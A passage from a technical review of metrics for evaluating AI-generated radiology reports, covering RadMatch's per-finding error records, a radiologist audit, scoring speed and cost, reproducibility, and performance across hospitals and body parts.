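The significant-error count ranks A above B for the right reason. But it weights all significant errors equally, so a draft that missed the enlarged heart would get the same score as B. The record keeps each error's tier and type, so a hospital that considers a wrong side more serious could apply its own weights without rerunning the language model.

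RadMatch also stores the model's written reasoning for each match and grade, similar to GREEN's explanations. The model might have reached the same verdict without that reasoning, so the record reliably shows only how the verdicts produce the score.

### Radiologists check the record

A record lets people check each of a metric's decisions. Corbière and colleagues had three radiologists do this for 60 studies: 24 chest CTs, 24 CTs of the abdomen and pelvis, and 12 chest X-rays. Thirteen report generators wrote most of the candidate reports, and six of the reports were normal templates. The radiologists saw both reports, along with RadMatch's decisions, and confirmed or corrected each of the 1,091 decisions.

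| RadMatch's decision | Share confirmed |
|---|---|
| Which findings match | 98.5% |
| No error | 99.4% |
| An error, whatever its significance | 93.6% |
| An insignificant error | 86.2% |
| A significant error | 75.0% |
| A minor or major difference in an attribute | 72.7% |

RadMatch is good at finding differences but worse at classifying them as significant or insignificant. Of the 100 errors that RadMatch classified as significant, the radiologists kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected four. They also upgraded ten insignificant errors to significant and added three that were not in the record. By their judgement, there were 88 significant errors, and RadMatch had correctly identified 75 of them (85%).

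The mistakes partly cancel out in the total, and RadMatch's count was within one error of the corrected count in 53 of the 60 studies. The mistakes therefore matter less to someone who uses only the total than to someone who relies on individual entries, which are the reason for having a record. RadMatch was weakest on abdominal CT, where the radiologists kept 43 of 61 significant errors and confirmed fewer than half of the attribute differences that it had graded minor or major.

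Only one radiologist reviewed each study, so the audit can't separate RadMatch's mistakes from that radiologist's personal standards. This matters most for significance, because two radiologists reading the same CT report often disagree about it. A second reviewer might have kept some of the 25 significant errors that the first one changed, and changed others.

The radiologists also saw RadMatch's decisions before making their own, which probably raised agreement. Someone checking a list may not look hard for errors that aren't on it, so RadMatch could have missed more errors than the three the radiologists added. Corbière and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages measure how often experts accept RadMatch's decisions after seeing them, not how often RadMatch agrees with a radiologist who reads the reports unaided.

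When a count is wrong, the record can help show why. Corbière and colleagues had a language model identify the main cause of disagreement in each of the 20 ReXVal reports on which RadMatch differed most from the radiologists. RadMatch counted too many errors in 11 reports, usually because it graded a difference too harshly or split one observation into several. It counted too few in nine, usually because it graded a difference or a match too leniently. No radiologist identified these causes, so they are only a rough guide, but a developer could at least use them to decide which instructions to look at first.

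### What a total can hide

On a large set of abdominal CT scans, the Merlin model made 6.50 significant errors per report and MedGemma 1.5 4B made 6.77. The models also differ little when these errors are split into missed and unsupported findings, since Merlin made 1.52 unsupported significant claims per report and MedGemma made 1.54.

The individual records show the hysterectomies described earlier. Merlin reported a hysterectomy in 84% of studies and in 86% of those whose reference report mentions a prostate. On a second dataset, it reported one for 76% of patients with a prostate. On both datasets, over 90% of its unsupported significant claims were about surgically removed organs.

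If Merlin stopped making those claims, it would make roughly 5.1 significant errors per report on the first dataset, fewer than any other model tested on it. The true gain would be smaller, because Merlin would also miss the real operations that it now reports correctly. Even so, a single repeated phrase may be keeping a mid-ranked model from first place, and the total does not show this.

A developer could have found this fault without a record. GREEN's summary would probably have listed "hysterectomy" as the typical false finding, and a developer who suspected the problem could have got the 84% from a text search of the drafts. The 86% is harder to get because it requires comparing what the candidate says about one organ with what the reference says about another. It is also more convincing because it rules out the possibility that the dataset contains many women who have had the operation.

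CT-CHAT, another CT model, has a milder version of the same problem. It reported atelectasis in 57% of studies whose reference mentions it and in 49% of those whose reference doesn't. For emphysema, the figures were 65% and 58%. These statements seem to depend very little on the image. A better model, NV-Reason-CT, reported atelectasis in 47% and 11% of studies, respectively. CT-CHAT's score hardly reflects the problem. RadMatch counted only 0.47 unsupported significant claims per report, so many of the false mentions must have been in the routine tier.

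Records also let people challenge a score. For one chest CT, RadMatch counted four significant errors in NV-Reason-CT's draft. One was a catheter running from the oesophagus into the stomach, which the reference didn't mention. The patient was on a breathing tube, so a feeding tube would be quite likely, and the radiologist may have left it out of the report. Someone who sees the catheter on the image can overrule that entry, which reduces the count to three.

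Users can also inspect and change the rules behind a score. RadMatch puts every surgically removed organ in the notable tier, so each false report of a hysterectomy counts as a significant error. A user who thinks this error is harmless in a man's report, because any doctor would notice it, could move it to the routine tier and recalculate the score. I expect most radiologists would object, but they could see exactly which rule had changed.

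### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

These examples show that experts who built a metric can learn from its records. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether the records help other people make better decisions. Corbière and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether RadMatch's record speeds up auditing a model.

The closest evidence comes from a tool that flags errors in reports written by radiologists. *RadCLARE* found errors in 4.19% of 571,264 final reports written before a hospital introduced the tool and in 0.85% of 873,030 written afterwards. The rate fell for CT, MRI and X-ray reports. This makes it plausible that radiologists correct more mistakes when software points them out.

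The study is weak evidence about metrics, though. It compared two periods, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the result. Nobody could have checked 1.4 million reports by hand, so software must have counted most of the errors. If the same software also flagged them, the count would leave out any errors it failed to detect. Radiologists also received warnings about their own reports, which they could check against the image, whereas a developer reading an explanation of a GREEN score didn't write the report and may not be able to check it that way.

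A direct test would be fairly simple. Radiologists could correct AI drafts using a score alone, a written explanation or a full record. Researchers would measure how long the corrections took and how many significant errors remained in the final reports. Developers could try to find a known fault in a generator under the same three conditions. Some of the entries should be wrong, like a quarter of the significant errors RadMatch listed in the audit, because people may be less likely to question a detailed and mostly accurate list.

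## Scoring reports at volume

A metric that records every finding is only practical for a large test set if people can afford to run it. Speed is the most obvious cost, but scalability has six parts:

- *Time*: how long a pair of reports takes, and on what hardware.
- *Money*: what the computing costs.
- *Privacy*: whether patients' reports have to leave the hospital.
- *Expert labels*: how much work radiologists must do before the metric can run.
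- *Repeatability*: whether the same two reports get the same score next time.
- *Reach*: whether the scores are still meaningful at another hospital or for another body part.

### Time for 10,000 pairs

The ReXGradient-160K test set has 10,000 studies, so evaluating one report generator on it means scoring 10,000 pairs of reports. A radiologist who spent two minutes on each pair would need about 333 hours. The table shows how long several metrics would take at the speeds that Ostmeier et al. (2024) and Corbière et al. (2026) published.

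| Metric | Hardware | Seconds per pair | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE (2024) | Not stated | 0.015 | 2.5 minutes |
| GREEN, one pair at a time (2024) | One A100 | 3.75 | 10 hours |
| GREEN, four at a time (2024) | One A100 | 1.06 | 2.9 hours |
| GPT-4 (2024) | OpenAI's servers | Up to 22 | Up to 61 hours |
| RadMatch, chest X-ray, one at a time (2026) | Two RTX 5090s | 7 to 13 | 20 to 35 hours |
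| RadMatch, chest X-ray, 32 at a time (2026) | Two RTX 5090s | 0.6 | 1.6 hours |
| RadMatch, body CT, one at a time (2026) | Two RTX 5090s | 50 | 138 hours |
| RadMatch, body CT, 32 at a time (2026) | Two RTX 5090s | 4.0 | 11 hours |

The A100 is a data-centre graphics card, and the RTX 5090 is a newer consumer card. Because the hardware differs, the table can't show which method needs less computation.

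RadMatch's 0.6 seconds per pair may be too low for this test set because it comes from ReXVal, where a pair takes 7.2 seconds when run alone. RadPref's reference reports come from ReXGradient-160K itself, and its pairs take 12.6 seconds each when run alone. If running 32 pairs at a time speeds up scoring by the same factor there, 10,000 pairs would take about 2.8 hours.

Running many pairs at once shortens the whole job but makes each pair slower. With 32 CT pairs in progress and one finishing every four seconds, each takes about 128 seconds, compared with 50 when run alone. A hospital that checks a single draft before a radiologist signs it should run that draft alone. A hospital with 5,000 CT studies to check each week could finish them in under six hours by running 32 at once, instead of 69 hours one at a time.

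These speeds are good enough for testing a finished model, even on CT, but training is more demanding. For example, scoring eight drafts for each of 50,000 chest X-rays, or 400,000 drafts in total, would take less than two hours with ROUGE, almost three days with RadMatch and almost five days with GREEN.

### What the computing costs

Huang and colleagues paid less than $0.03 per 100 pairs for the judgements in their metric, which uses the model Jev to judge whether one report supports each statement in the other. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would cost about $2.50. A version with seven questions per statement scored 624 pairs in 10.2 minutes, or about one a second.

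Neither figure includes splitting the reports into statements, which a second language model does beforehand on local hardware. That step could take most of the total time. In RadMatch, extracting the findings takes 65% to 71% of the total, although RadMatch records more about each finding than Jev's splitter does. Huang and colleagues didn't time the whole process against other metrics, so it's unclear how much faster theirs is overall.

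RadMatch's main running cost is electricity. A chest X-ray pair uses 1.6 to 2.7 watt-hours and a body CT pair about 11. At an assumed $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, 10,000 pairs would cost $3 to $5 for chest X-rays and about $21 for CTs, plus the price of the cards. Processing the same amount of text with a commercial judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, would cost roughly $60 for the X-rays and $140 for the CTs at September 2026 prices.

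ReportQA needs far more answers than Jev, because its judge model answers nearly 100 questions about each candidate report, or about a million for 10,000 reports. Jev judged about 12 statements per pair in one sample. Even if every ReportQA question needed its own request at Jev's price, scoring 10,000 reports would cost only about $20. Paying the radiologists who help define the findings and attributes for each new dataset probably costs more.

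### Cheaper judges

*Distillation*, which trains a small model to copy a large one's answers, can reduce the computation a judge needs. GREEN, for example, trained its 7-billion-parameter judge on GPT-4's analyses in about 40 hours of A100 time. On ReXVal, the judge's error counts agreed with the radiologists' as well as GPT-4's did, and it took about one second per pair instead of up to 22.

GPT-4 first had to analyse 100,000 pairs, so the small model saves time overall only after it has scored roughly another 100,000. That is equivalent to evaluating about 43 generators on the official MIMIC-CXR test set. A public metric can easily reach that number, but a hospital that distils a private judge for one type of scan might never do so.

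*Fine-tuning* a model on radiologists' ratings is another option. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-30B on about 1,500 rated paragraphs from RaTE-Eval. The trained model scored the test set in 36 seconds on one A100, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 22.3 minutes through Anthropic's online service. At the trained model's speed, 10,000 similar paragraphs would take about 15 minutes.

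Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain that difference. The two models are different and ran on different hardware, and Claude had to write out error counts as well as a score, while the trained model writes a single number. Much of the speedup probably comes from the shorter output. The speed is also of limited use beyond RaTE-Eval, because the trained model did well there but poorly on RadEvalExpert.

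A hospital that can't spare radiologists to rate 1,500 paragraphs could try putting a few rated examples in the judge's instructions. With ten examples, GPT-4.1 mini's τ on RaTE-Eval rose from 0.445 to about 0.49. The gain was similar whether the examples came from RaTE-Eval or from a chest X-ray dataset.

Asking a judge fewer questions can also save money without making it worse. When Huang and colleagues asked Jev one question per statement instead of seven, they sent it 43% to 45% less text, and τ changed by less than 0.01. They also tried to save money by having Jev select the relevant sentences before each judgement, but the selection took so many requests that the total cost rose by 56%.

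Letting a judge reason at length before it answers is slow and often brings little benefit. In RadMatch, the judge model Gemma 4 31B took 7.8 times as long with reasoning on, and its τ on ReXVal changed by only 0.004. Bologna and colleagues found that extra reasoning could even lower τ. With GREEN's prompt, Claude Opus's τ on RaTE-Eval fell from 0.449 at low reasoning effort to 0.200 at high effort, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly, from 0.347 to 0.373.

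### Keeping reports inside the hospital

GREEN and RadMatch can run on a hospital's own computers, but Jev can't, at least in the form Huang and colleagues tested. Their software splits the reports into statements locally, then sends each statement to an outside company along with the whole other report. With about 12 statements per pair, each report leaves the hospital in full around six times.

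This hardly matters for public, anonymised test sets. For real patients' reports, using an outside service usually requires anonymisation and approval, which could easily cost more than the computing. Bologna and colleagues give this concern as a reason to study open models.

Open judges can match commercial ones, as they did in RadMatch, but this depends on the model and the method. With Bologna and colleagues' prompt, Qwen3-30B had a τ of 0.209 on RaTE-Eval before fine-tuning, compared with 0.463 for Claude Opus 4.6.

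### Getting the same score twice

ROUGE and BLEU each give the same score every time they compare the same two texts, but a language model may not. How much its scores vary depends largely on its *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At zero, the model picks the most likely next word. Even then, tiny rounding differences can change the score when a graphics card processes several requests together.

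Huang and colleagues scored the same 50 pairs from RadEvalExpert five times with each metric.

| Metric | Temperature | Pairs with the same score every time | Typical τ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0 | 100% | 1.000 |
| RadFact | 0 | 88% | 0.928 |
| RadMatch | 0 | 82% | 0.965 |
| RadMatch | 1 | 10% | 0.662 |
| Jev, one question | Not stated | 0% | 0.990 |

Jev's scores never repeat exactly because they are sums of probabilities with many decimal places, but the reports' ranking barely changes. The test slightly favors Jev because it reused the same split statements each time, while the other metrics started again from the full reports.

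RadMatch is much less stable at temperature 1, and it also agreed less with the radiologists in this sample (0.400 instead of 0.468). Huang and colleagues used temperature 1 in their main comparison of metrics, so that comparison probably understates RadMatch's performance slightly.

Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch at temperature 0 with a different judge, Gemma 4 31B, and found it more stable. Over four runs, 99.5% of the chest X-ray pairs got the same error count every time, but only 76% of the CT pairs did. One CT report's count varied by four errors, which would matter to someone checking that report but barely changes an average. The mean for the whole CT set varied so little that rerunning the metric is unlikely to explain a difference of more than about 0.06 errors per report between two generators.

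CRIMSON's scores varied more between runs. Users can't set the temperature of its judge, GPT-5.2, and across five runs the score stayed the same for 62% of the pairs in ReXVal and 19% of the CT pairs.

Changing the judge model has a much larger effect. On the 624 reports in RadEvalExpert, RadMatch counted an average of 2.63 significant errors per report with GPT-4.1 and 2.20 with GPT-5.2, although both judges ranked the reports about equally well. A hospital that switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 to monitor its drafts would see the error count fall by 16% without any change in the drafts. By comparison, the best and third-best generators on MIMIC-CXR differ by only 0.20 errors per report.

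A hospital can keep an open model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged for years, which helps reproduce scores. Even with the same weights, moving RadMatch to different hardware or changing how many pairs ran at once changed the counts for 7% to 26% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Corbière and colleagues recommend publishing the RadMatch version and the name of the judge with every score.

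### Six hospitals

Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024), in *ReXamine-Global*, tested whether metrics still work when radiologists write differently. They took 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then added a few errors to make a candidate report. Two doctors split the reports between them and counted the errors in each.

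Seven metrics then scored each candidate twice, once against the original report and once against the rewritten version without errors. The two comparisons should give the same score, because only the style of the reference differs. Six of the metrics gave significantly different scores at every hospital. In Saudi Arabia, for example, the average BLEU-2 was 0.13 against the originals and 0.70 against the rewritten versions. The exception was FineRadScore, which uses GPT-4 to count the lines in a report that need correcting.

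The next table shows how well six of the metrics agreed with the doctors when they used the original reports. The figures are Spearman correlations, which, like Kendall's τ, compare rankings on a scale from -1 to 1 but are usually further from zero. A positive figure means the metric tended to give worse scores to reports with more errors.

| Metric | Australia | Germany | Lebanon | Saudi Arabia | Taiwan | United States |
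|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineRadScore | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.24 | 0.04 | -0.06 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.00 | 0.19 | -0.25 | -0.01 | 0.08 | -0.11 |
| RadGraph F1 | -0.06 | 0.21 | -0.27 | 0.09 | -0.21 | -0.20 |
| BERTScore | -0.26 | 0.17 | -0.28 | -0.25 | -0.07 | -0.11 |
| BLEU-2 | -0.48 | -0.21 | -0.44 | -0.20 | -0.35 | -0.31 |

With 40 reports per hospital, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3, so many of the differences between hospitals could be due to chance. But BLEU-2's figure was negative at all six hospitals, meaning it tended to give higher scores to reports with more errors. Report length may explain this. When the original was a single sentence, GPT-4 padded it with statements about normal findings, so the candidate had few errors but also few words in common with the original. When the original was long,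 GPT-4 had more chances to make errors but also more words to copy.

Rewriting the references in the candidates' style raised FineRadScore's agreement at five of the six hospitals and doubled it to 0.69 in Germany. A hospital could do the same before scoring, but it would need to check that the rewriting doesn't change any findings. In this study, an expert checked only ten of the 240 rewritten reports.

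FineRadScore's success is also less general than it looks. GPT-4 generated the errors and also checked for them, which may have made them easier to find. Bologna and colleagues later tested FineRadScore on RaTE-Eval with three newer judge models. Its τ was between 0.14 and 0.21, while GREEN's was between 0.34 and 0.43 with the same judges.

### Other body parts

Ostmeier and colleagues tested a version of GREEN trained only on chest X-rays on 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports. It miscounted the significant errors by an average of 5.31 per pair, compared with 0.70 on chest X-ray reports. The CT pairs contained about three times as many errors, so a fairer comparison is 58% of the average count on CT and 23% on chest X-rays. Further training that included 50,000 pairs from X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound reports reduced the CT figure to 34%.

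Fifteen pairs are too few to say much about abdominal CT in general. The counts treated as correct also seem to have come from GPT-4, which could be wrong, so the test may only show how well GREEN imitates GPT-4 on CT reports.

In CTest-Metric, Sharma and colleagues had experts rate chest CT reports from seven generators, using the 25 reports from each generator on which eight metrics disagreed most. GREEN had the highest Spearman correlation with the experts' ratings, at 0.70, followed by RadGraph F1 at 0.53. The four text-similarity metrics had correlations between 0.26 and 0.35.

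They also had a language model insert errors into correct reports. With one error, GREEN fell by 0.08 and RadGraph F1 by 0.09. With multiple errors, GREEN fell by 0.61 but BERTScore fell by 0.02. A developer who relied on BERTScore could therefore easily miss that a generator gets most of a CT report wrong.

GREEN did much better on CTest-Metric than on the CT set from Corbière and colleagues, probably because reports from real generators vary more in quality than the edited reference reports in that set. All the reports in CTest-Metric come from one dataset, so the test doesn't show how these metrics would do at other hospitals.

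Extending RadMatch to a new body part takes a set of worked examples instead of more training. Corbière and colleagues provide eight sets, including ones for brain MRI, mammography and abdominal ultrasound. But they tested agreement with radiologists only on chest X-rays and on CT of the chest and abdomen. Agreement can vary by body part as well as by type of scan. When Bologna and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge on RaTE-Eval, τ was 0.65 for spine reports and 0.39 for arm reports.

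### The cost of checking each site

A fast metric that fails at new sites can score many reports but doesn't scale to many hospitals. It may be enough for a research group that only compares models on MIMIC-CXR, but not for a company that monitors drafts in 50 hospitals, because at some of them it might score the worse drafts higher, as BLEU-2 did in all six hospitals above.

The company could have radiologists check the metric at each hospital, but this would soon take longer than running it. If two radiologists each marked 200 reports at two minutes per report, one hospital would take about 13 hours and 50 hospitals about 670. RadMatch could score well over a million chest X-ray reports in that time. A slower metric that works everywhere would therefore scale better for this company than a fast one that needs checking at every site.

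Someone still has to show that the slower metric works everywhere, and testing it at a few hospitals first would take much less work than testing it at all 50. The best ones to start with are probably those whose reports look least like the ones the metric's developers used. In ReXamine-Global, FineRadScore agreed least with the doctors on the German reports, which were machine translations with odd terms such as "ateal".

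## Where the three criteria conflict

Some conflicts between the criteria exist only because today's judge models are slow, costly or inaccurate, and better models should ease them. Others would remain even if a judge were instant, free and always right, so anyone using a metric has to decide which criterion to prioritize.

### Does keeping a record lower agreement?

RadMatch's full record agrees with radiologists about as well as a single call that asks the same judge model for only a number, except on the total number of CT errors, where the record's agreement is clearly lower (0.53 against 0.66).

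Corbière and colleagues asked the judge in a single call for the number of clinically significant errors, but on three of the four test sets its answer was closer to the radiologists' count of all errors than to their count of significant ones.

| Errors per report | Radiologists, significant | Radiologists, all | Single call | RadMatch, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 1.17 | 1.64 | 1.69 | 1.17 |
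| RadPref | 1.36 | 2.64 | 2.29 | 1.40 |
| Chest and abdomen CT | 0.77 | 2.64 | 2.40 | 1.15 |
| RadEvalExpert | 3.94 | 4.67 | 3.43 | 2.18 |

On the CT set, the single call's count agreed about as well with the radiologists' counts of insignificant errors (0.46) as with their counts of significant ones (0.42). RadMatch's significant-error count agreed much less with the insignificant errors (0.17) than with the significant ones (0.45). The judge in the single call seems to have counted nearly every difference it found. That helps it predict the total, but a developer who took the number literally would think the CT drafts had three times as many significant errors as the radiologists found. On RadEvalExpert, by contrast, both methods counted too few errors, and the single call came closer to the radiologists' count.

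Part of the record's weakness on total CT errors probably comes from RadMatch's rules. When a draft gets only minor details of a finding wrong, RadMatch grades the match as partial and doesn't count an error. The radiologists logged small differences as errors, and 14% of their errors were about certainty. If the reference has "possible" and the draft has "probable", a radiologist might log an error that RadMatch leaves out. The record stores every grade, so a user could add the partial matches to the count without rerunning the judge.

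On RadEvalExpert, the single call agreed with the radiologists' significant errors slightly better than RadMatch's count of significant errors did (0.56 against 0.52). Counting all the errors in the same RadMatch record raised its agreement to 0.57, which was enough to close the gap.

### Stated scores and calculated scores

A record explains a score only if a fixed rule connects the two. Bologna and colleagues found that judges often agree better with radiologists when they state a score themselves. They compared four prompts:

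- *GREEN*: the judge lists errors and matched findings, and code calculates the score.
- *VERT*: the judge makes the same lists, then states an overall score between 0 and 1.
- *Formula*: the judge calculates the score itself, using a formula in the prompt.
- *Rubric*: the judge chooses a score from described bands, such as 0.90 to 1.00 for near-perfect agreement.

With $M$ matched findings, $S$ significant errors and $I$ insignificant ones, the formula was

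$$\text{Score} = \frac{M}{M + 2S + 0.5I}$$

This is a sensible formula. In the invented case, candidate A omits the spine and scores 3/3.5, or 0.86, while candidate B puts the effusion on the wrong side and scores 3/5, or 0.60. The table shows τ on the half of each test set that Bologna and colleagues used to choose a prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 mini, RadEvalExpert | Gemini 2.5 Flash, RadEvalExpert | GPT-4.1 mini, RaTE-Eval | Gemini 2.5 Flash, RaTE-Eval |
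|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.350 | 0.346 | 0.409 | 0.313 |
| VERT | 0.369 | 0.357 | 0.443 | 0.386 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.210 | 0.375 | 0.335 |
| Rubric | 0.292 | 0.286 | 0.445 | 0.119 |

The formula's poor results are weak evidence against calculated scores. When a report has no insignificant errors, this formula and GREEN's both depend only on the ratio of significant errors to matched findings, so they rank reports identically. The weights are therefore unlikely to explain a fall from 0.350 to 0.081. More likely, GPT-4.1 mini made arithmetic mistakes or counted differently under the longer instructions. Calculating the score in code would rule out arithmetic mistakes.

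VERT's lead over GREEN is harder to dismiss, because code does calculate GREEN's score. On the other half of the data, VERT led by 0.03 to 0.04 on RadEvalExpert and by nearly 0.1 on RaTE-Eval. VERT still lists errors, but no rule links the list to the score, so if a radiologist strikes out a wrong entry, nobody can recalculate the score.

Whether a stated score agrees with radiologists better than an error count does also depends on what the radiologists recorded. In RadEvalExpert, they recorded error counts. The total number of errors in GREEN's lists correlated with those counts at a τ of 0.51 to 0.56, depending on the judge, compared with 0.33 to 0.37 for VERT's stated score. In RaTE-Eval, experts graded each report from 0 to 5, and τ was 0.19 to 0.25 for the error count and 0.43 to 0.45 for VERT.

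A calculated score can also match expert grades well if its weights are fitted to them. Bologna and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 500 graded paragraphs from RaTE-Eval, using only the error counts and matched findings in GREEN's lists from three judges, and the scores calculated from them. It reached 0.486 on the test set, compared with 0.489 for a regression on the same judges' stated VERT scores. A score calculated by a fixed rule can therefore perform almost as well as one based on the judges' stated scores. However, the fitted formula needs expert grades and three commercial judges, and its weights may not suit another hospital.

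Most of this conflict therefore comes from poorly chosen formulas. A small part may be unavoidable, because a radiologist's overall grade can depend on how errors combine. For example, two small errors might be harmless separately but together suggest the wrong diagnosis. A formula that reproduced every such judgement would be too complicated for anyone to check.

### Asking GPT-4 which report is better

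A 2024 experiment by Ostmeier and colleagues seems to show that breaking the judgement into parts improves agreement with radiologists. They gave GPT-4 a reference and two generated reports and asked which generated report was more accurate. Its answer matched the radiologists' preference 23% of the time. When GPT-4 instead listed each report's errors and the findings that matched the reference, the report with the higher GREEN score was the radiologists' choice 68% of the time. Choosing the report with fewer listed errors matched their preference 60% of the time.

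GPT-4 could also call the two reports equal, so its 23% score doesn't necessarily mean it did worse than guessing. The test left out pairs on which the radiologists disagreed, so "equal" presumably always counted as wrong. If GPT-4 had called two thirds of the pairs equal and chosen correctly in 68% of the rest, it would have scored 23%. Many pairs may well have looked equal, since the same simple captioning model generated both reports.

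The experiment shows that a list of errors can produce a usable preference when a direct question fails. It is weak evidence that the list improves a judge's understanding, and the single-call method's good results in 2026 suggest that newer judges don't need the list.

### How much computation does meaning require?

RadMatch's results with eight judge models suggest that, beyond some threshold, a larger judge understands reports little better. Improving a metric's grasp of meaning therefore may not always reduce the number of reports it can score. Six of the judges, from open models with about 30 billion parameters to GPT-6 Astra, had a τ between 0.79 and 0.82 on ReXVal. A seventh, the lighter Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reached 0.75. On significant CT errors, all seven were between 0.40 and 0.48.

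The eighth judge, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5 4B, had a τ of 0.38 on RadEvalExpert, where the others reached at least 0.51, and only 0.17 on significant CT errors. It counted 10.97 errors per CT report, while the others counted between 2.2 and 2.9.

This collapse may have more to do with failures to account for every finding than with errors in clinical judgment. RadMatch's judge has to assign each finding to a match or to a list of unmatched findings. If the output still fails the software's check after two retries, RadMatch keeps the valid matches and treats any remaining findings as unmatched. An effusion that both reports describe correctly can then count as two errors, one missing finding and one unsupported finding. MedGemma's output often failed the check, especially on long CT reports.

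Another way to use more computation is to have a model reason for longer before it answers. Bologna and colleagues tried this with GREEN's prompt on RaTE-Eval.

| Judge model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.434 | 0.432 | 0.299 | 0.205 |
| Claude Opus | 0.441 | 0.449 | 0.359 | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.427 | 0.369 | 0.395 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.347 | 0.341 | 0.373 |
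| GPT-5 mini | – | 0.350 | 0.348 | 0.275 |
| GPT-5 | – | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.041 | – | 0.285 | – |

Both Claude models lost more than half their agreement between low and high effort. Most of the changes for the GPT models are small enough to be chance. Only Qwen3 30B clearly benefited, and it started from almost no agreement at all. (Its "medium" result comes from a separate version of the model that always reasons.)

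The Claude results may have occurred because a judge that reasons longer finds more small differences and labels more of them significant. Lu and colleagues saw a similar effect when a second pass made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less tolerant of harmless changes. The experiment used only GREEN's prompt, so other scores might not be affected in the same way.

Cheaper judges most often fall short in telling which errors matter. Jev, the low-cost judge that Huang and colleagues tested, gives an error about a healed rib the same weight as one about a collapsed lung. It almost matched RadMatch on total errors in RadEvalX (τ of 0.573 against 0.580) but was well behind on significant errors, and the gap was even larger on 200 candidates from RadEvalExpert (0.259 against 0.485).

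The conflict between meaning and volume comes from the limits of present tools, since a free and instant judge would remove it. The conflict is already mild for anyone who can run a 30-billion-parameter model.

### Nobody can read every record

Interpretable metrics also need more computation. For a pair of CT reports, RadMatch's judge generates about 3,100 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas a bare count takes one or two. Faster hardware will reduce the computing time, but not the time people need to read the output.

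The radiologists who audited RadMatch reviewed an average of 18.2 decisions per study, so 1,000 studies would produce about 18,200 decisions. Checking them all would take about 76 hours, if we guess 15 seconds for each. That total depends heavily on the type of scan.

| 1,000 studies of one type | Decisions per study | Total decisions | Hours at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 8.1 | 8,100 | 34 |
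| Chest CT | 17.7 | 17,700 | 74 |
| Abdominal CT | 23.8 | 23,800 | 99 |

A radiologist who spent two minutes comparing each pair of chest X-ray reports without a metric would need about 33 hours for 1,000 pairs. Checking the whole record could therefore take as long as comparing the reports by hand.

Checking only the errors that RadMatch labels significant would be much quicker. The audit had 100 of these, or about 1,670 per 1,000 studies, which would take about seven hours to check. But this would only catch false alarms. The radiologists also found 13 significant errors that RadMatch had missed or labeled insignificant. At that rate, 1,000 studies would contain about 220 more that nobody would check.

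Software can summarise any number of records, as RadMatch's dashboard does. For the model NV-Reason-CT, the dashboard combines the records of 1,549 chest CTs. The most common major mistake in describing a finding was reversing its status, for example by calling an abnormal lymph node normal. The model's reports correctly conveyed 38% of significant findings overall but only about 20% of those with a measurement, because the reports rarely include sizes. A developer can learn this in minutes and then open the individual findings behind any of the figures.

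A summary shows only the patterns that someone thought to count, and the entries it summarizes may be wrong. Corbière and colleagues had a language model explain some of RadMatch's disagreements with radiologists. A model could review every record in the same way, but someone would then have to check its reviews. This conflict is inherent, because an explanation is useful only if a person has time to read it.

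### Fixed rules over extracted findings

The most developed compromise, used by both RadMatch and RadSEM, is to let a language model extract and compare findings while code calculates the score. *RadSEM* points out that users can then tell whether a disputed score comes from the rewriting, the matching or the scoring. In RadMatch, a radiologist's correction similarly shows which rule or worked example needs changing.

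This arrangement is slower and sometimes agrees less with radiologists. RadMatch needs three or four calls to the judge for a typical chest X-ray pair. Its fixed rules also exclude errors that radiologists would count, as in the tally of total CT errors. RadSEM was tested on deliberately altered reports rather than against radiologists' ratings, so it is unknown how much its rules reduce agreement.

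Using multiple calls is worthwhile whenever someone will act on individual errors. For ranking ten models, a single call would probably produce much the same order.

### Small trained judges

Training can make a small model useful for a narrow task. MedGemma-4B, in one pass, recognised 49.0% of report pairs with a significant error and 9.0% of pairs with only harmless differences. After Lu and colleagues trained it on 4,000 artificial pairs, those figures rose to 75.5% and 80.0%.

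Learning the output format probably explains part of this gain, since an untrained model that breaks the format fails on both kinds of pair. Still, a model of this size can learn to judge a few differences in a short report. The trained judge also lists each error and its type, so it is interpretable as well as fast.

By contrast, the Qwen3 model that Bologna and colleagues trained returns only a score with one decimal place, so it can distinguish at most 11 levels of quality, and it doesn't explain its scores. It is very fast, but it did poorly on RadEvalExpert, and users can't detect such a failure from the score alone. Small judges suit a hospital or research group that scores many reports of one type and can first check the judge on its own reports.

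### A cheap metric with sampled audits

Another compromise is to score every report with an inexpensive method and keep full records for only a sample. A company with 10,000 chest X-ray drafts to evaluate could score them all with a single call each to an open judge, run RadMatch on 500 chosen at random, and have a radiologist check 50 of those records. At the audit's rate, the radiologist would make about 400 decisions in less than two hours.

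The sample has to be random. If the company ran RadMatch only on the drafts that scored worst on the low-compute metric, it would miss errors that metric can't detect.

A random sample can also correct the cheap scores. Let $\bar{y}_n$ be RadMatch's average count in the sample, $\bar{x}_n$ the cheap metric's average in the same sample, and $\bar{x}_N$ the cheap metric's average over all the drafts. A better estimate of RadMatch's average over all the drafts is

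$$\hat{y} = \bar{y}_n + b\,(\bar{x}_N - \bar{x}_n)$$

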